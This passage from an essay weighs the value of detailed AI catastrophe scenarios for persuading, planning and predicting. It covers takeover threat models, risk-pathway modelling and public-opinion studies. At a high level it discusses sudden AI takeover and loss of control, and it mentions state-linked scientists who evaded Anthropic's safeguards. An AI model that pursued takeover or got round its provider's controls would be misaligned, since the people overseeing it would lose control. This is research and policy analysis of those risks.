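In the gradual case, few would try to prevent the hazard because it is something most people want. Nearly all the safeguards against a sudden takeover come before the superintelligence exists. This helps explain why people who fear a sudden takeover often see little point in describing how it would kill anyone, since knowing the system's method wouldn't help if nothing can stop it once it exists.

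Regulators have adopted this kind of analysis. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a model could cause large-scale harm. The code lists four such risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI companies mostly work on the first step of these pathways. Under their safety frameworks, they test whether a model has a capability that could start one, and the result can lead to a safeguard such as Anthropic's filter on biology questions.

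Chin warns that much of each chain lies outside the developers' control, where risk management is less mature. The laboratory in Smith's story, for example, isn't an AI company. Chin's flowcharts also have no probabilities and show only one scenario for each risk, so they can help someone decide where to put a safeguard but not how much to spend on it.

Details also help a scenario's critics. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and "two or three vague paragraphs" on the killing. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, takes *AI 2027* as the main example. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that somebody would notice the preparations for a worldwide attack. These objections are possible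 because the scenario gives a year and a method. Its defenders could reply with an estimate of how much material the robots would need and how fast ships could carry it, which both sides could check.

### Stories that are wrong or too narrow

Under the conjunction rule, each added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely true, so almost any detailed story will turn out to be wrong somewhere. People who avoid giving examples fear that if a critic refutes one, the audience will dismiss the whole warning. Readers of titotal's review of Yudkowsky's nanobot scenario argued about whether an audience should do so.

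One remedy is to publish several different stories, as Critch and Tsimerman did, so that the argument doesn't depend on any one of them. An author can also say which details matter. In Smith's story, the boy's broken heart could be any other grievance, but the story fails if no laboratory would ever fill such an order. We don't know how well readers take in such explanations. But if an author refuses to give any example, a critic may reasonably conclude that there is nothing behind the warning.

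A story can also draw attention to the wrong danger. One expert interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praises the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom for making the subject easy to discuss, but says the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Tetlock's experiments on imagined scenarios support this worry. Officials who had just read Smith's story might concentrate on lone teenagers and overlook the state-linked scientists whom Anthropic caught evading its controls.

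A planner can reduce this problem by asking which safeguards would also help if the story were different. Stricter checks on mail-order customers would stop the boy but not a state with its own laboratories. Routine sequencing of viruses could detect a new disease whether it came from the boy, a state or nature.

### Ideas for attackers

Some people who worry about AI won't describe methods in public because they don't want to give ideas to other people or to AI systems, which learn from text on the internet. The concern about AI systems has some basis, since later models imitated Microsoft's "Sydney", but learning to imitate a moody character is very different from learning to carry out an attack.

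Defenders often need less detail than attackers. Smith's story names no virus or supplier, but it still draws attention to laboratories that might fill dangerous orders. When defenders do need the details, one precedent is computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it.

Secrecy makes the warning harder to judge, though. Someone who claims to know how AI could kill everyone may be right, but if they won't explain how, everyone else has to take it on trust. A government could let a few independent experts read the full version and publish their verdict. This would work for a particular biological method, but not for the claim that a superintelligence would invent something nobody has thought of.

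### Whether doom stories help AI companies

Marcus thinks a decade of talk about extinction has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors give them more money whenever someone says AI will kill everyone. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its products as the work of geniuses whom nobody else can understand. He would rather have people question why the industry's own staff count as the experts than argue about whether the risk is 10% or 1%.

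In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) reports that the technology critic Paris Marx calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI products and plays down everyday harms. Wennerberg disagrees about the motive and presumes that the researchers mean what they say. Marcus also thinks at least some people in the companies believe their warnings. He objects to the effect of the warnings, and that objection doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

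That effect is hard to measure. Better products and rising revenue also gave investors reasons to invest, so their money isn't good evidence that warnings of extinction work as advertising. The reaction to Coxon's post also included proposals that could hurt the industry. Smith reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. Companies don't usually advertise in order to slow their own work, although a slowdown could suit the leading ones if it also held back their rivals.

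The objection is strongest against vague warnings. Saying that AI could end the world makes the product sound powerful without requiring anything specific of its maker. When the warning is that a certain model could help someone make a virus, regulators can demand a safeguard, which can hurt the maker's business. Anthropic, for instance, loses customers because of its biology filter.

Part of Ball's objection is that even an accurate scenario could be the wrong thing to discuss if it lets the industry choose the subject. He and Marx also assume that attention to extinction takes attention away from other subjects, and researchers can test that assumption.

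### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different effects of AI.

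The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some effects by chance, so they adjusted for this, and an asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after the adjustment.

| What people rated | First test | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
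| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 suggests a distraction, but it fell just short of statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The June participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people worry less about bias or lost jobs.

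The experiments are weaker evidence about scenarios, because no participant read a detailed story. They also measured concern, while critics often mean that the warnings divert time and money. A legislator can worry equally about deepfakes and extinction but have time to write only one bill this year. To test that claim, researchers could count the parliamentary hours, news articles and research grants devoted to present harms before and after September 2026. If those totals kept growing, critics would have to explain what the warnings had crowded out.

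### Which warnings people respond to

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, by asking 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

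Despite its title, the study compared topics rather than levels of detail. Losing a job is easier to picture than extinction, but it is also more familiar and more likely to happen to the reader. Vividness alone didn't help, since people disliked one message, a very short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, so much that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

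Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives randomly assigned groups the same warning at different levels of specificity. One group might read only that AI could cause a deadly pandemic, and another might read Smith's story. Researchers should measure more than fear, for example by asking both groups which safeguards would help and how likely a pandemic from some other source is. The answers would help show whether the story taught its readers anything or only focused their attention on teenagers.

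Trippenbach and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public and might not be able to. Ten months later, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) gives 6.1 million views for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. None of the three posts described a scenario, so detail doesn't explain the difference. Lichtenberg credits the timing, since most Americans had come to oppose new data centres by then. Forlini adds that the attack on Hugging Face had just given people a tangible example of AI going wrong. If she is right, Coxon's post didn't need a scenario because readers already knew of a real incident.

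Lichtenberg also describes "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon is right or wrong.

Polls since then show widespread concern. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the post. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two polls can't show that concern rose during the month, because being concerned about a threat isn't the same as thinking it could end humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues cite earlier polls in which around 60% of people were already worried about losing control of AI. Coxon may have changed how much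 people talked about the risk more than how many worried about it.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These figures don't isolate the effect of any one warning, because three years of news separate them.

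Concern about extinction also hasn't persuaded most Americans to abandon AI. They want to slow its development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt others, as in Smith's scenario of the teenager, than about AI itself threatening humanity, as in the Sable scenario.

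### A story that moved the stock market

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. Lichtenberg (2026) describes it as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38%. As DePorre (2026) points out in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, the memo clearly stated that it was not a prediction.

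On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, about 1.7%. According to *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an issue of a finance newsletter, the delivery company DoorDash lost 6.6%, the investment firm KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%. DePorre called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

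"Partly" is probably right. Investors were also reacting to new American tariffs, and Anthropic had just announced that its AI could modernise the kind of old software that IBM earns money maintaining. A falling share price also doesn't show that investors believed the story, because a trader who thought it was nonsense but expected others to panic would still have had a reason to sell first.

The episode shows that a story can have the effects of a prediction despite a disclaimer. The story's detail was also useful. Within four days Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, and investors could compare two arguments about unemployment and spending. A one-line warning that AI might hurt the economy would have given Citadel much less to answer. We can't yet say which side was right, because the story is set in 2028.

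### Persuading, planning and predicting

An AI scenario can be useful for testing preparations even if it is a poor forecast. A fire drill might assume that a fire starts on the third floor on a Tuesday morning. That particular fire is unlikely, but the drill still shows whether the doors open. The unlikelihood would matter if the building's insurer predicted the same fire. Many arguments about scenarios come from judging them by a purpose they weren't written for.

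| Purpose | What the story needs | How to tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading | Details that people recognise from their own lives | Their estimate of the risk moves closer to what the evidence supports |
| Planning | A failure that existing safeguards might not handle, even if it is unlikely | Somebody finds a weakness and fixes it |
| Predicting | No more detail than the question requires | Later events match the stated probabilities |

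Better evidence could settle whether stories help attackers, crowd out other problems or make readers overestimate one danger, but not whether a government should spend its time on drills or forecasts, or whether frightening people is an acceptable way to win support for a law.

The aim of informing readers conflicts most with the aim of persuading them. Suppose the best evidence supports a 5% chance of some disaster and a reader starts at 1%. A story that raises the reader's estimate to 5% has informed them, but one that raises it to 30% has misled them, even though a campaigner might consider it more successful. Nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe well enough to say exactly when a story becomes misleading. An author can still help by giving their own probability for the outcome next to the story, so that readers don't have to guess it from how frightening the story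 is.
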